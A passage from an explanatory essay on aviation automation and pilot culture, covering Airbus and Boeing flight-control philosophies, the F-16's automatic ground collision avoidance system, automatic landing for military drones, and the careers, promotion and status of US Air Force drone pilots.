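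| Structural load | Software limits it to 2.5 g | No fixed limit |
| The two pilots' controls | Separate sidesticks that do not move together | Linked columns that move together |

The figure of 67 degrees follows from the load limit. In a level turn, the load in g is one divided by the cosine of the bank angle, or about 2.6 at 67 degrees. A steeper level turn would exceed the load the structure has to withstand in normal service.

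These limits apply while the A320's sensors and computers are working properly. If enough of them fail, the software drops some or all of the limits and the aircraft flies more like a conventional one. A crew can force this by switching off computers, though normal procedures do not call for it. The 777 has a switch for the same purpose.

Airbus argued that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead should be able to pull the stick all the way back and get the aircraft's maximum safe performance, without having to judge how close it is to a stall. Boeing argued that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that a pilot may need to exceed the aircraft's design limits to save it. Defenders of Boeing's view often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet near San Francisco in 1985. The crew pulled around 5 g to recover, damaging the tail, and landed safely. However, a limit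 on bank angle might have prevented the roll that began the dive.

Bernard Ziegler, who championed the Airbus system, was a former fighter pilot and test pilot, so the disagreement was not simply between pilots and engineers. Boeing also had commercial reasons for its choice. It designed the 777 with eight airlines, several of which already employed many crews trained on older Boeings, so keeping the familiar control columns reduced the cost of retraining. Airbus had fewer existing customers to please and wanted its own models to handle alike. Boeing has not always kept to its principle, since software on the 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down while pilots tried to raise it.

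Supporters of either design can cite accidents in its favor. Giving software final authority can be dangerous, as it was in 2008 when a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false data to the flight computers, which twice pitched the aircraft down, injuring more than a hundred people. When Chesley Sullenberger landed his A320 on the Hudson a few months later, stall protection let him hold the nose up without fear of stalling, although investigators found that another software feature had weakened his final commands.

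The 2009 crash of an Air France A330, which killed 228 people, is weaker evidence than either side suggests. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the stall protection was no longer active when a pilot held the nose up. Critics also blame the separate sidesticks, because his colleagues could not feel what he was doing. But linked controls do not guarantee that a crew will notice a mistake. The Boeing 777 has them, yet in 2013 three Asiana pilots let one get too slow on its approach to San Francisco, and three passengers died.

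As with crew size, the relevant accidents are too rare for their rates to show which design is safer. If one design had a fatal loss of control once in every 20 million flights and the other once in every 10 million, each would need about 460 million flights before a standard test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The 777 has flown a small fraction of that, mostly on longer routes than the A320. Airbus's accident reviews put both aircraft in the newest generation of jets, which has a far lower rate of loss-of-control accidents than the generation before. This is good evidence for fly-by-wire with some kind of protection, but it cannot show which kind is better.

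Because of how Boeing saw the pilot's role, it designed the 777's automation to resist a dangerous manoeuvre rather than prevent it. There is no sound basis for saying that either this design or the limits Airbus set on the A320 made its aircraft less safe.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots have had a similar argument over automation in combat. In the Korean War, a radar gunsight threatened to turn the fighter pilot into a push-button operator. Veterans of the Second World War were the slowest to accept it, and others listened to them because they had the most kills. But younger pilots who mastered the device became more lethal, according to The Strategy Bridge's account of Fino's book. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further than a gunsight because it takes control of the aircraft.

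The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which usually happens because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, which would prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

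The system compares the aircraft's position and speed with a stored map of terrain heights. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g. When that path comes too close to the ground, the software performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Defence Blog notes that the pilot does not have to do anything but can override the system.

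The main difficulty is deciding when the system should pull up. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 450 metres during a 5-g pull-up, and about 180 metres for every second before the pull-up starts. Starting the pull-up a second earlier would make the recovery safer, but the system would also interrupt pilots who were diving on purpose and about to pull up themselves. Fighter pilots train at low level and attack in dives, so an unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack, expose the aircraft to enemy fire or cause a collision with another aircraft in the formation.

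This was a serious objection, and the developers wrote the requirements to address it. In order of priority, the system had to do no harm, avoid impeding the pilot, and prevent collisions. Under the second requirement, according to Air Combat Command, the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". An alert pilot should normally pull up before the software does. Ranking collision prevention last makes sense if pilots would switch off a system that bothered them.

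The system took about three decades to enter service. Engineers flew early versions on a research F-16 in the 1980s, but the Air Force didn't start installing it across its F-16 fleet until 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Much of the delay had technical causes. The system needed precise navigation, detailed terrain maps and digital flight controls, and the older F-16s had analogue ones. Money was also short until the Defense Department, which had been ordered in 2003 to halve its accident rate, paid for a new round of development and testing. Pilots' reluctance to give up control probably added to the delay, because it raised the standard of proof and gave commanders little reason to hurry. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much time this reluctance added.

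In May 2016, a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness during a hard turn, and Auto GCAS saved him by rolling his F-16 upright. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes the trainee's meeting that August with the people who had tested the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The highest count, on Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, is 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The totals differ because they date from different times, and there are more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s have two seats.

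The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives an earlier count of 11 pilots saved by about the end of 2020, or nearly two a year. If such accidents were about as frequent before 2014, one or two people may have died for each year of avoidable delay. The F-35 received the system in 2019.

Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues (2016) found that test pilots trusted the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System because it rarely intervened needlessly, it recovered the aircraft much as a pilot would, and their training had shown it working. Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year of service and found that they generally accepted it. Its reputation and stories of pilots it had saved mattered, as well as its measured reliability. These pilots already had the finished system, so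 the results cannot show how their predecessors would have reacted to a cruder one in the 1990s.

Pilots' resistance therefore probably both delayed and improved Auto GCAS. An early version that often pulled up unnecessarily might have saved some lives, but pilots could have switched it off, and its bad reputation might have delayed its successor. It also helped that the system largely fit their idea of flying, since it acts only when the pilot has stopped flying effectively. The Air Force was slower to automate ordinary landings, even for the Predator drone.

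## Who was allowed to fly American military drones

The US Air Force and the US Army both flew medium-sized drones over Iraq and Afghanistan, often for the same ground troops, but chose different people to fly them. The Air Force used rated officers, who until 2010 had all trained on crewed aircraft, and they landed the Predator by hand. The Army used enlisted soldiers, who rank below commissioned officers, and a computer landed its newer drones. Some critics concluded that the Air Force was losing aircraft because of its traditions.

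### Two ways to land a drone

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a study for the FAA, explains that a Predator pilot sat in a ground control station with a joystick, rudder pedals and the view from a forward-looking camera that covered only 30 degrees. A crew at the airfield took off using a local radio link, handed the aircraft over by satellite to a crew in Nevada for the mission, and took it back for the landing. In Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes*, Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded the wing at Kandahar, compared the view to looking through a soda straw. At the end of a mission the aircraft was so light that landing it in a crosswind was like flying a paper aeroplane.

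The Army's Shadow and Sky Warrior (now the Gray Eagle) used the Tactical Automatic Landing System. A radar antenna on the ground tracked a transponder on the drone and measured its direction and height. Software compared this position with the planned descent path and sent the drone commands for speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushed the drone too far off the path, the software broke off the approach, flew it around and tried again. The Shadow's operators could not see the landing. An observer outside told them when the drone had touched down, and they stopped the engine.

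Army operators landed an older drone, the Hunter, by hand. An operator stood beside the runway with a controller like those used for model aircraft, and had to reverse left and right whenever the drone flew towards him. In the accident records that Williams analysed, which run to 2004, landing errors contributed to 7 of the Hunter's 32 accidents, and TALS failed in 6 of the Shadow's 24. Automation had removed the operator's landing errors, but its own failures made up about as large a share of the accidents. The system probably improved later. According to an executive at AAI, which made the ground station, the Army had flown more than 100,000 missions with TALS by 2009, and he remembered very few landing incidents that the system had caused.

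### The Pentagon's figures for Predator losses

In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, criticised the Air Force for leaving automatic landing out of the Predator's budget. His office released figures on the aircraft lost in Class A mishaps, the military's most serious category of accident.

| | Share | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Predators bought since 1994 | | 195 |
| Lost in Class A mishaps | 33% of those bought | 65 |
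| Lost through human error | 36% of losses | about 23 |
| Lost during landing | about 15% of losses | about 10 |

The last row depends on how one reads an email from Young's spokesman. According to the email, quoted in *No Robot in the Loop Here!*, a post on Military.com, about 15 per cent "of the total" were lost on landing. If the total meant all 195 aircraft, the Air Force would have lost 29 on landing, more than its total losses from human error. Route Fifty took the figure to mean 15 per cent of the accidents, which gives ten.

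Automatic landing could therefore have saved about ten Predators in 15 years, a little under a sixth of those lost. This is close to a maximum, because it assumes that the system never failed and that no landing crash had a mechanical cause. A system that prevented four landing losses out of five would have saved eight. Ten aircraft were worth $24 million at the 2003 price of $2.4 million each, without sensors. It is unclear whether that would have covered the cost of fitting the system to the whole fleet.

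Young expected a larger benefit from combining automatic landing with better ground stations. He said the two together would cut Predator losses by 25 per cent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is about 16 of the 65 aircraft lost, so better ground stations would have had to prevent at least six of those losses.

Young also blamed the lack of automatic landing for the Air Force's higher loss rate than the Army's. Those ten crashes are too few to support that, because without them the Air Force would still have lost 55 Predators, or 28 per cent of those it had bought, instead of 33 per cent. A Pentagon spokesman later admitted that he had no Army data for comparison.

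### Why the two fleets are hard to compare

In *Enlisted or Officer Drone Pilots?*, Rafnson (2010), an Air Force major, reached the opposite conclusion from Young's. He argued that Army drones crashed 3.6 times as often as Air Force drones and that the officers' better qualifications were a likely reason. But he got this ratio by adding up the accident rates of three Army models and dividing by the sum for three Air Force models. The small, cheap Shadow, with 375 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, accounts for most of the Army's total. The Army's I-Gnat-ER, which has almost the same wingspan as the Air Force's Predator, had 26 accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with the Predator's 45. This is only weak evidence in the Army's favour, because the Army had just 25 of these aircraft and Rafnson read the rates off a chart.

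The share of a fleet that crashes also depends on how much the fleet flies. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007), a review of the Predator's 30 Class A mishaps up to 2006, reports that Predators flew fewer than 3,000 hours in 1997 and almost 60,000 in 2006. The yearly number of accidents rose, but the rate fell from 23 per 100,000 hours in 1997–2003 to less than 11 in 2004–2006. The F-16 followed a similar course in its early years. The Army's Sky Warrior was so new in 2009 that it had little record to compare.

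More than two-thirds of the 30 mishaps began en route, where automatic landing would not have helped. All the landing mishaps happened in 2004–2006, while the number of crews was more than doubling. The first Predator pilots had usually completed two or three tours on another aircraft, but by then the average newcomer had completed one. This suggests the rapid expansion contributed to the landing accidents. It also strengthens the case for automatic landing, which does not need an experienced pilot.

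The ground station caused trouble in every phase of flight. Pilots could not override the autopilot with the flight controls and had to go through four menus to switch it off, which took about seven seconds. The keystrokes for controlling the lights and cutting the engine were nearly the same. One pilot accidentally erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. Investigators can attribute such an accident to human error or bad design, which may partly explain why published estimates of the share of drone accidents involving human error ranged from 16 to 68 per cent.

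The post on Military.com suggested that the Air Force kept hand landing out of tradition. But the Air Force's Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, took off and landed by itself from the start, which is evidence against a general objection to automation. The Predator was an older design, and the Air Force was stretching it to meet enormous demand for video from two wars. Still, pilots' idea of flying did influence which fixes seemed natural. Walsh complained that he had to type commands to the Predator, and he would have found a stick and rudder easier. To improve the pilot's main display, the Air Force based a new one on fighter displays, but Williams notes that this did not solve all the known problems.

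### Automatic landing on the Reaper

The Air Force retired the Predator in early 2018. On 7 August that year, the service made its first automatic landing with the current version of the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, according to General Atomics' *USAF Completes First Auto-Land Using MQ-9 BLOCK 5* (2018). Operational test pilots first tried the system in February 2021 (Rio Rosado, *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*, 2021). The test squadron judged it ready in July. In August, 12 years after Young's criticism, an attack squadron used it on a training flight, which Bernard's *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability* (2021) describes as a first for the squadron's wing.

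The main reason was that the Air Force had changed its war plans and wanted to scatter its aircraft among small airfields, particularly in the Pacific, to make them harder for an enemy to hit. A Reaper that needed its own landing crew could only go where that crew was waiting, but with automatic landing, a distant crew could bring it down by satellite. Exercises showed that about 10 people could deploy with the aircraft instead of 55, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* (2021) describes how, in the July 2021 test, the squadron deliberately used pilots and sensor operators who had never handled a Reaper's takeoff or landing.

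The landing technology had changed too. TALS needed a radar at the airfield, which would have been a burden at a remote strip. Early procedures for the Reaper's system required the drone to taxi along the runway while the crew marked reference points. In the July test, the crew used the drone's camera to mark the points during flight, so the drone could land at an airfield where no Reaper had been.

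Better technology explains why the Air Force could land Reapers automatically at unprepared airfields in 2021 but not in 2009. It doesn't explain why pilots landed Predators by hand at large, permanent bases such as Kandahar, where there was room for a radar. The Air Force could probably have adopted automatic landing sooner at those bases. A tight budget, the pressure of the wars and pilots' habits are all plausible causes of the delay. By 2021, most Reaper pilots had also made drones their career, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which cause mattered most.

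### Promotion and the career drone pilot

Until 2010 the Air Force had no separate career for drone pilots. It borrowed pilots from crewed aircraft, usually for one tour. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) reports that, according to officials, commanders generally sent their less competitive pilots. From 2006 to 2012, drone pilots were promoted at lower rates than every other group of pilots in five of seven promotion rounds for major and seven of eight for lieutenant colonel.

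From 2013 to 2017 the gap mostly closed. In eight of ten promotion rounds at those two ranks, drone pilots' rates were within ten percentage points of other pilots'. The exception was promotion to colonel.

| Officers promoted, out of those eligible | Drone | Fighter | Bomber | Transport and tanker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To major, 2014 | 29 of 31 (94%) | 189 of 201 (94%) | 47 of 50 (94%) | 355 of 388 (91%) |
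| To lieutenant colonel, 2017 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75 of 90 (83%) | 18 of 23 (78%) | 143 of 199 (72%) |
| To colonel, 2016 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 32 of 51 (63%) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 34 of 65 (52%) |

One year's result for colonel means little when only five drone pilots were candidates. If each had had the same chance of promotion as other pilots, about 58 per cent, there would still have been about a one in ten chance that one or none of them would be promoted. But GAO found a notable gap across the whole period, which is harder to explain by chance.

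A shortage of staff posts for drone pilots may have contributed. Officers prepare for senior rank partly in these posts, and in 2018 the Air Force had 83 for drone pilots and 330 for fighter pilots, about 3 per cent of all drone pilot positions and 8 per cent of all fighter pilot positions. Officials said drone pilots had few staff posts because the career was new.

Air Force officials attributed the earlier low rates to the quality of the officers commanders had sent. Many drone crews suspected prejudice. For *Dark Horizon*, Byrnes (2015), an Air Force captain, surveyed 114 drone pilots and sensor operators (the enlisted crew members who work the cameras), and respondents repeatedly called themselves "second class citizens". Byrnes also gives specific examples. At one base, fighter pilots who signed drone pilots' evaluations ranked them only against other drone pilots, using wording that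 promotion boards did not accept. In one 2014 round of promotions to major, the board chose 7.5 per cent of drone pilots for full-time staff college, compared with 24.1 per cent of fighter pilots. GAO found that commanders nominated drone pilots for such courses at similar rates to other pilots, but nomination did not guarantee a place.

Both explanations can be true, because commanders sent their weaker officers to drones when the job had low standing, and those officers' records then kept its standing low. This cycle weakened once the Air Force recruited people specifically to fly drones. Between December 2013 and September 2018, these recruits and the pilots who had switched permanently rose from 58 to 83 per cent of all drone pilots. The Air Force had also told promotion boards to allow for the conditions in drone units. In 2014 GAO recommended that the Air Force analyse whether being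 a drone pilot itself affected promotion, but it never did, so nobody can say how much of the earlier promotion gap was due to prejudice.

### Medals and the shortage of crews

The armed forces also disagreed about how much honour drone crews deserved. In February 2013, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta created the Distinguished Warfare Medal for people who had an extraordinary effect on combat from a distance, such as drone and cyber operators. It ranked above the Bronze Star, which soldiers can earn for bravery under fire. Veterans' groups and members of Congress objected, mostly to this ranking. Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled the medal in April before anyone received it and instead proposed a small device to attach to existing medals.

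The Air Force later recognized drone crews in less conspicuous ways. It let them log combat time whenever their aircraft was in hostile airspace, wherever they were, and it renamed eight drone reconnaissance squadrons as attack squadrons. GAO's *Air Force* lists these among the measures meant to keep drone pilots from leaving.

The Air Force certainly had too few drone pilots. The number it needed rose from 1,366 in 2013 to 2,404 in 2018, while its need for fighter pilots hardly changed. Crews worked long hours with little time for training, and they went home to their families between combat shifts, which many said hurt their morale. Byrnes sorted his respondents' reasons for leaving into three groups: overwork, a culture biased towards traditional flying, and a feeling that they could not improve their situation. He had no comparison group of other pilots, who might have made similar complaints.

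The shortage continued after promotions improved, so low status alone does not explain it. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that the Air Force had been short of both drone pilots and sensor operators every year since 2016. One reason was that the Air Force still calculated how many instructors it needed from a 2009 course that took 49 training days, although the current course took 83. Officials also worried that sensor operators would leave for well-paid private jobs.

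### The Air Force's case for officers

Using enlisted pilots was an obvious way to find more crews, and the Army already relied on them. Rafnson, who had flown drones, makes the fullest case for keeping officers as pilots.

He based his argument partly on weapons, which about 83 per cent of the Air Force's larger drones could carry in 2009, compared with 13 per cent of the Army's. He also cited shared airspace. Army drones mostly flew low, in areas reserved for their own division, while Air Force crews had to coordinate with other aircraft on every mission. Finally, he argued that the flying was harder than it looked. The Predator's camera could not point straight down, and banking too steeply cut the satellite link. To keep a target in view from overhead, the pilot had to fly slightly sideways with the engine idling, losing height while staying clear of other aircraft.

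Supporters of the rule also note that whoever releases a missile must judge whether the target is lawful and may have to answer for the decision. They argue that a commission brings authority and accountability that enlisted rank does not. But the law of war binds soldiers of every rank, and enlisted soldiers already fire tank guns and artillery. The argument is more persuasive when someone senior is pressing for a strike, because a captain can probably refuse more easily than a sergeant can.

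Most of these are good reasons to train drone pilots thoroughly, but they don't show that the pilots must be officers. In 2010, under pressure to find more crews, the Air Force began to train officers who would fly only drones. It dropped the rule that a drone pilot must first learn to fly a crewed aircraft but kept the rule that the pilot must be an officer.

Rafnson also predicted that the Army would turn to warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers, as its drones became heavier and more lethal. Seven years later, enlisted operators were still flying the armed Gray Eagle, according to *AF RPA Training* (Matwick, 2017). Matwick, an Air Force officer who had flown both F-16s and drones, argued that the Army and Air Force used similar aircraft in the same airspace for the same customers. He concluded that service culture was the main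 reason for the remaining differences.

General Herbert Carlisle, who led Air Combat Command, disagreed, telling the Senate in 2016 that the Gray Eagle and the Reaper were "totally different systems". This is a fair point about the Reaper, which weighs more than four times as much as a Predator. But it is a weaker defence of the rule for the Predator, which was much closer to the Army's aircraft.

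### Enlisted pilots on the Global Hawk

Even the Air Force's senior enlisted leaders were divided over enlisted pilots, Losey (2015) reported in *Enlisted pilots?*, so the dispute was not simply between officers and enlisted airmen. In December 2015 the service decided to let enlisted airmen fly the Global Hawk, partly to relieve the pilot shortage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Enlisted drone pilots coming*. According to the Air Force Personnel Center's *AF introduces enlisted Global Hawk pilots*, rated officers would supervise them, and General Mark Welsh, the chief of staff, said it was too soon to discuss other aircraft.

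The Global Hawk carries no weapons and flies a route that planners program in advance, so its pilots mostly monitor it. That made it a sensible drone for starting a trial of enlisted pilots. It also threatened officers' jurisdiction the least, because only officers could still fly armed aircraft, and they kept authority over the enlisted pilots. In Abbott's terms, this was a subordinate settlement, like nurses supplying drugs under a doctor's instructions.

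The trial went reasonably well. The first three graduates were the service's first enlisted pilots since 1961, according to Air Education and Training Command's *EPIC accomplishment for Air Force's newest pilots*. The Air Force wanted enlisted pilots to fly about 70 per cent of Global Hawk missions by 2020. It planned to train 100 of them by then but fell about 25 short, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force previews plan to phase out enlisted drone pilots* (2021). In August 2021 JoAnne Bass, the Air Force's most senior enlisted member, called the enlisted pilots "masterful" and discussed expanding the programme, according to The War Zone's *Enlisted Pilots Operating Global Hawk Drones*.

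Three months later, Bass and the new chief of staff, General Charles Brown, told the pilots that the programme would end as the Global Hawk retired. Air Force Times' *Plan to give enlisted pilots new jobs back on track after complaints* (2022) reports that those with a college degree could become officers, and the others could take enlisted jobs such as flight engineer, loadmaster or refuelling specialist. The Global Hawk's retirement explains why the pilots needed new jobs, but not why their options did not include flying the Reaper, which had been short of pilots for years. Retraining them would have cost money, but so would training new officers. The most likely reason is that the Air Force preferred to have officers at the controls of armed aircraft, although its leaders did not put it that way.

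### Drone careers in 2026

The Air Force has been removing the remaining formal barriers for officers who fly only drones. Nuzzi reports that in 2025 their drone flying alone began to qualify them for command pilot, the highest of the Air Force's three pilot ratings. Enlisted airmen have gained much less. The Air Force has not replaced the Global Hawk programme with a route to the Reaper, and enlisted airmen must still become officers before they can fly one.

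The rest of the military is less strict about the rank of drone pilots. *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, began looking for about 100 drone pilots from all the services for a competition. The unit also wants to set up a standing registry of operators. An Air Force captain and an Army sergeant could both be listed there as drone pilots, though only the Air Force would require a commission for the job.

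## How each armed service's self-image affected which unmanned weapons it bought

The Air Force preferred to have officers fly its drones. Critics more often complain that the service was slow to buy drones at all, because the pilots who ran it had little interest in aircraft without a pilot on board. They call this the "white scarf syndrome", after the silk scarves of early airmen.

### The Air Force's late start with the Predator

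Robert Kinney and David Rayman, both serving air officers, made the critics' case around 2017 in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. Their strongest example is the Predator's first combat deployment, in 1995, when Army, Navy and Marine pilots flew it over Bosnia from a base in Albania and the Air Force sent nobody. Ehrhard, who rejects the critics' explanation, mentions only one Air Force pilot in the aircraft's 30-month trial. Kinney and Rayman also cite a history of the Predator in which Navy officers describe the drone to a roomful of Air Force fighter, bomber and U-2 pilots, who respond with wisecracks and snorts.

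The Air Force had shown earlier signs of neglecting drones. In the 1991 Gulf War, it was the only service without a reconnaissance drone. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA in 1992 and later became defense secretary, complained that the Air Force had refused that year to share the cost of an aircraft without a pilot.

General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, changed course by setting up a Predator squadron in August 1995, before the Pentagon had decided which service should have the aircraft. A council of senior officers chose the Air Force that December, and the defense secretary confirmed the choice in April 1996. Fogleman told Ehrhard that the Predator had clearly done well enough in Bosnia for the Pentagon to field it, and he wanted airmen to operate it. The Army was crashing its Hunter drones at an alarming rate, and he thought the Army would "just screw it up" if it got the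 Predator too.

The Predator changed little in those months, which suggests that the obstacle was social. But there was also new evidence in its favor, because it performed well in a large exercise that spring and then over Bosnia. Fogleman was also defending the Air Force's jurisdiction. Pride in flying may have made some pilots scorn the Predator, but it also convinced Fogleman, their chief, that no other service should have it. Kinney and Rayman see the same pattern in the 1950s, when the Air Force embraced ballistic missiles largely because it feared that someone else would control them.

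Some of the earlier reluctance was reasonable. The Air Force took over the aircraft while it was still a prototype, and Pentagon testers had found its reliability, manuals and pilot training deficient. The squadron's first commander recalled having to "start from scratch", down to the bins for spare parts.

### Three decades of drones that came and went

Ehrhard searched for cases of pilots obstructing drones and found none "of any consequence". His main counterexample is the Lightning Bug, a jet drone that the Air Force launched from under a transport aircraft's wing and, in later years, caught by helicopter as it parachuted down. It flew about 3,400 missions in the Vietnam War. During the heavy bombing of December 1972, monsoon cloud kept most crewed reconnaissance aircraft away, and drones took nearly all the photographs of bomb damage. Few people knew about the programme because the National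 Reconnaissance Office (NRO), a secret agency best known for spy satellites, had paid for much of it.

Secrecy also complicates Ehrhard's funding figures. He estimates that intelligence agencies paid for more than 40 per cent of American drone development between about 1960 and 2000, twice as much as the next largest contributor. He then argues that the Air Force contributed more than 60 per cent, by including drones that it helped develop and flew for those agencies. But by his own figures, the Air Force's budget could have supplied little more than a fifth of the money. Some of the costs are also uncertain. His study gives totals from $850 million to almost $2 billion for one secret drone of the 1980s.

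The 1970s matter more to Ehrhard's case, because buying drones is stronger evidence of commitment than flying drones that another agency has paid for. Two successive chiefs of staff, John Ryan and George Brown, promoted drones, and by 1972 the Air Force was running 14 of the country's 16 major drone programmes. In 1974 it accounted for 97 per cent of the money that the armed services and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, requested for drone research. Its bomber and fighter commands also fought each other for years over control of the drones, which strongly suggests that pilots did not simply want to be rid of them.

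None of these projects led to a lasting fleet. Ehrhard gives a different mixture of reasons for each.

| Drone | Intended use | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Red Wagon, about 1961 | Photographing the Soviet Union | A Pentagon official moved the money to a crewed spy plane, over the Air Force's objection |
| D-21, 1962–71 | Flying over China at more than three times the speed of sound | All four missions failed, and President Nixon stopped flights over China |
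| Compass Arrow, 1966–74 | Flying over China at very high altitude | Its cost rose from $35 million to $250 million, and it was ready only after the flights had stopped |
| Compass Dwell, 1970–73 | Long patrols along the border with the Soviet bloc | European controllers would not clear it to fly near airliners |
| Compass Cope, 1971–77 | The same, at higher altitude | Costs doubled, two crashed, and the crewed U-2 could carry more |
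| BGM-34C, late 1970s | Reconnaissance, jamming and bombing in Europe | It was costly and could fly too few missions |
| Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System, 1980s–1992 | Tracking Soviet mobile missiles | The largest version cost more than $1 billion each, and the Cold War ended |

Even a planner with no attachment to pilots might have rejected the BGM-34C, a drone that succeeded the Lightning Bug. A unit flying 18 jamming missions a day would have needed eight launch aircraft and 25 recovery helicopters, at a cost of $35.3 million a year. A wing of 72 F-4 fighters cost $25 million a year and could fly hundreds of missions a day. The drone's radio link was also vulnerable to jamming, and the recovery helicopters would have had to hover within range of Soviet missiles.

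Ehrhard gives arms control as another reason. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union would have counted an armed, air-launched drone with a range of more than 600 kilometres as a cruise missile, even if it carried no nuclear weapon. The negotiations may have discouraged planners, but they were probably not decisive. An Air Force and Army study had recommended cancelling the BGM-34C in December 1977, and the Air Force disbanded its drone group in March 1979, three months before the two presidents signed the treaty. A later treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles of intermediate range, and Ehrhard expected it to obstruct armed drones too, but the Air Force armed the Predator in 2001 while that treaty was still in force.

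Ehrhard's study also contains some evidence against its finding of no significant resistance. In 1962 the head of the fighter command "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft", according to an officer who had tried to interest him in one. Air Force officials reportedly insisted that the prototype of the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System carry a pilot, although the drone was supposed to fly itself. Ehrhard was a retired Air Force colonel and worked for the service's chief of staff when the study came out. None of this refutes his account of the costs and failures, but it makes the finding look too strong.

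He does recognise one cultural bias, a preference for weapons over support. When budgets shrank after the Cold War, a senior fighter pilot told him that the service could not afford "anything but shooters". This preference hurt crewed reconnaissance aircraft as well as drones, so it had little to do with whether a pilot was on board.

In 2019 Lee, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, reached a different conclusion, attributing the Air Force's halting adoption of the Predator to competing norms within the service. This fits the split between a chief of staff who wanted the aircraft and staff officers who laughed at it. Lee also notes that in the early 2000s Congress routinely gave the Air Force money for more Predators than it had requested. The aircraft had by then proved itself in several conflicts, so immature technology is a weaker excuse than it had been in the 1970s.

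Grant dates another change to 2008, when the Pentagon's civilian leaders dismissed the Air Force's top leaders and drone purchases grew. The official reason for the dismissals was the mishandling of nuclear weapons, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates had also been publicly pressing the service for more drones. As in 1995, the service moved faster after its leadership changed.

### How beliefs and identity affected the choice of drone

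Pilots may have affected which kinds of drones the military bought, even if they did not keep drones out. This is closer to the argument of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025) by the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald. They ask why the United States had spent so much on unmanned weapons but had so few of the cheap, expendable drones that both sides use in Ukraine.

The book starts with two beliefs, the first being that new technology occasionally transforms warfare and gives a great advantage to whoever exploits it first. Its main champion was Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, for four decades. In the 1980s his office translated Soviet writing on automated warfare, according to Carl Rhodes's review of the book, and he cultivated junior officers who later rose to senior posts. People who held this belief wanted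 to find and hit distant targets faster, so they favoured sensors and long-range missiles.

The other belief, which spread after the Vietnam War, is that the American public will not tolerate casualties. Whether or not it is accurate, this belief favoured spending on weapons that keep American troops out of danger. Schneider thinks the evidence for it is mixed. According to the Hoover Institution, which hosted the book's launch, she said at the event that Americans are averse to casualties when they doubt the cause or expect to lose.

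After the attacks of September 2001, the second belief became more influential. The United States was fighting enemies that had almost no air defences, so slow drones could circle over a target for hours and strike precisely, with their crews thousands of miles away. Schneider and Macdonald argue that the focus on these drones led the United States to neglect cruise missiles, mines and communications that could survive a war against a strong opponent.

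Each service then favored unmanned weapons that fit its identity. Schneider said that the Air Force has been more willing than the other services to adopt unmanned aircraft, but in ways that promote its "core idea about strategic air power". The book also attributes the Air Force's interest in drones to insecurity. The service has been independent only since 1947, and it tends to take on missions that might otherwise go to someone else. This explanation is consistent with Fogleman's reasons for wanting the Predator.

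Ehrhard's account of Compass Dwell, a propeller-driven drone adapted from a glider, supports part of this argument. One version flew for almost 28 hours, and its makers expected the drone to cost about $1.5 million with sensors and ground equipment. The closed airspace over Europe was the main obstacle, but Ehrhard adds that the design did not fit the Air Force's image of a futuristic aircraft. The Air Force replaced it with Compass Cope, a larger jet that faced the same airspace problem and cost far more. More than twenty years later, the Air Force adopted the Predator, another slow, propeller-driven drone, which Ehrhard considers the only close parallel to Compass Dwell.

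Wes Hutto, reviewing the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, finds its causal argument unclear. Schneider and Macdonald emphasise individual champions such as Marshall, but in their narrative the champions succeed only when a war creates demand for what they are promoting. If the wars decided the outcome, the champions may have mattered much less. Rhodes thinks the book underrates practical demand. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could watch one place for longer than crewed aircraft could, and commanders wanted that regardless of what they believed about casualties or military revolutions.

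The book also says very little about the CIA, although the agency paid for the Gnat 750, a forerunner of the Predator, to fly over the Balkans. This is a serious omission for a theory about service identity, because pilots did not run the CIA and it had no tradition of air power to protect, yet it chose much the same kind of drone as the Air Force later did. That suggests the usefulness of a long-endurance drone explains a good deal of its success.

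### The Navy's strike drone that became a tanker

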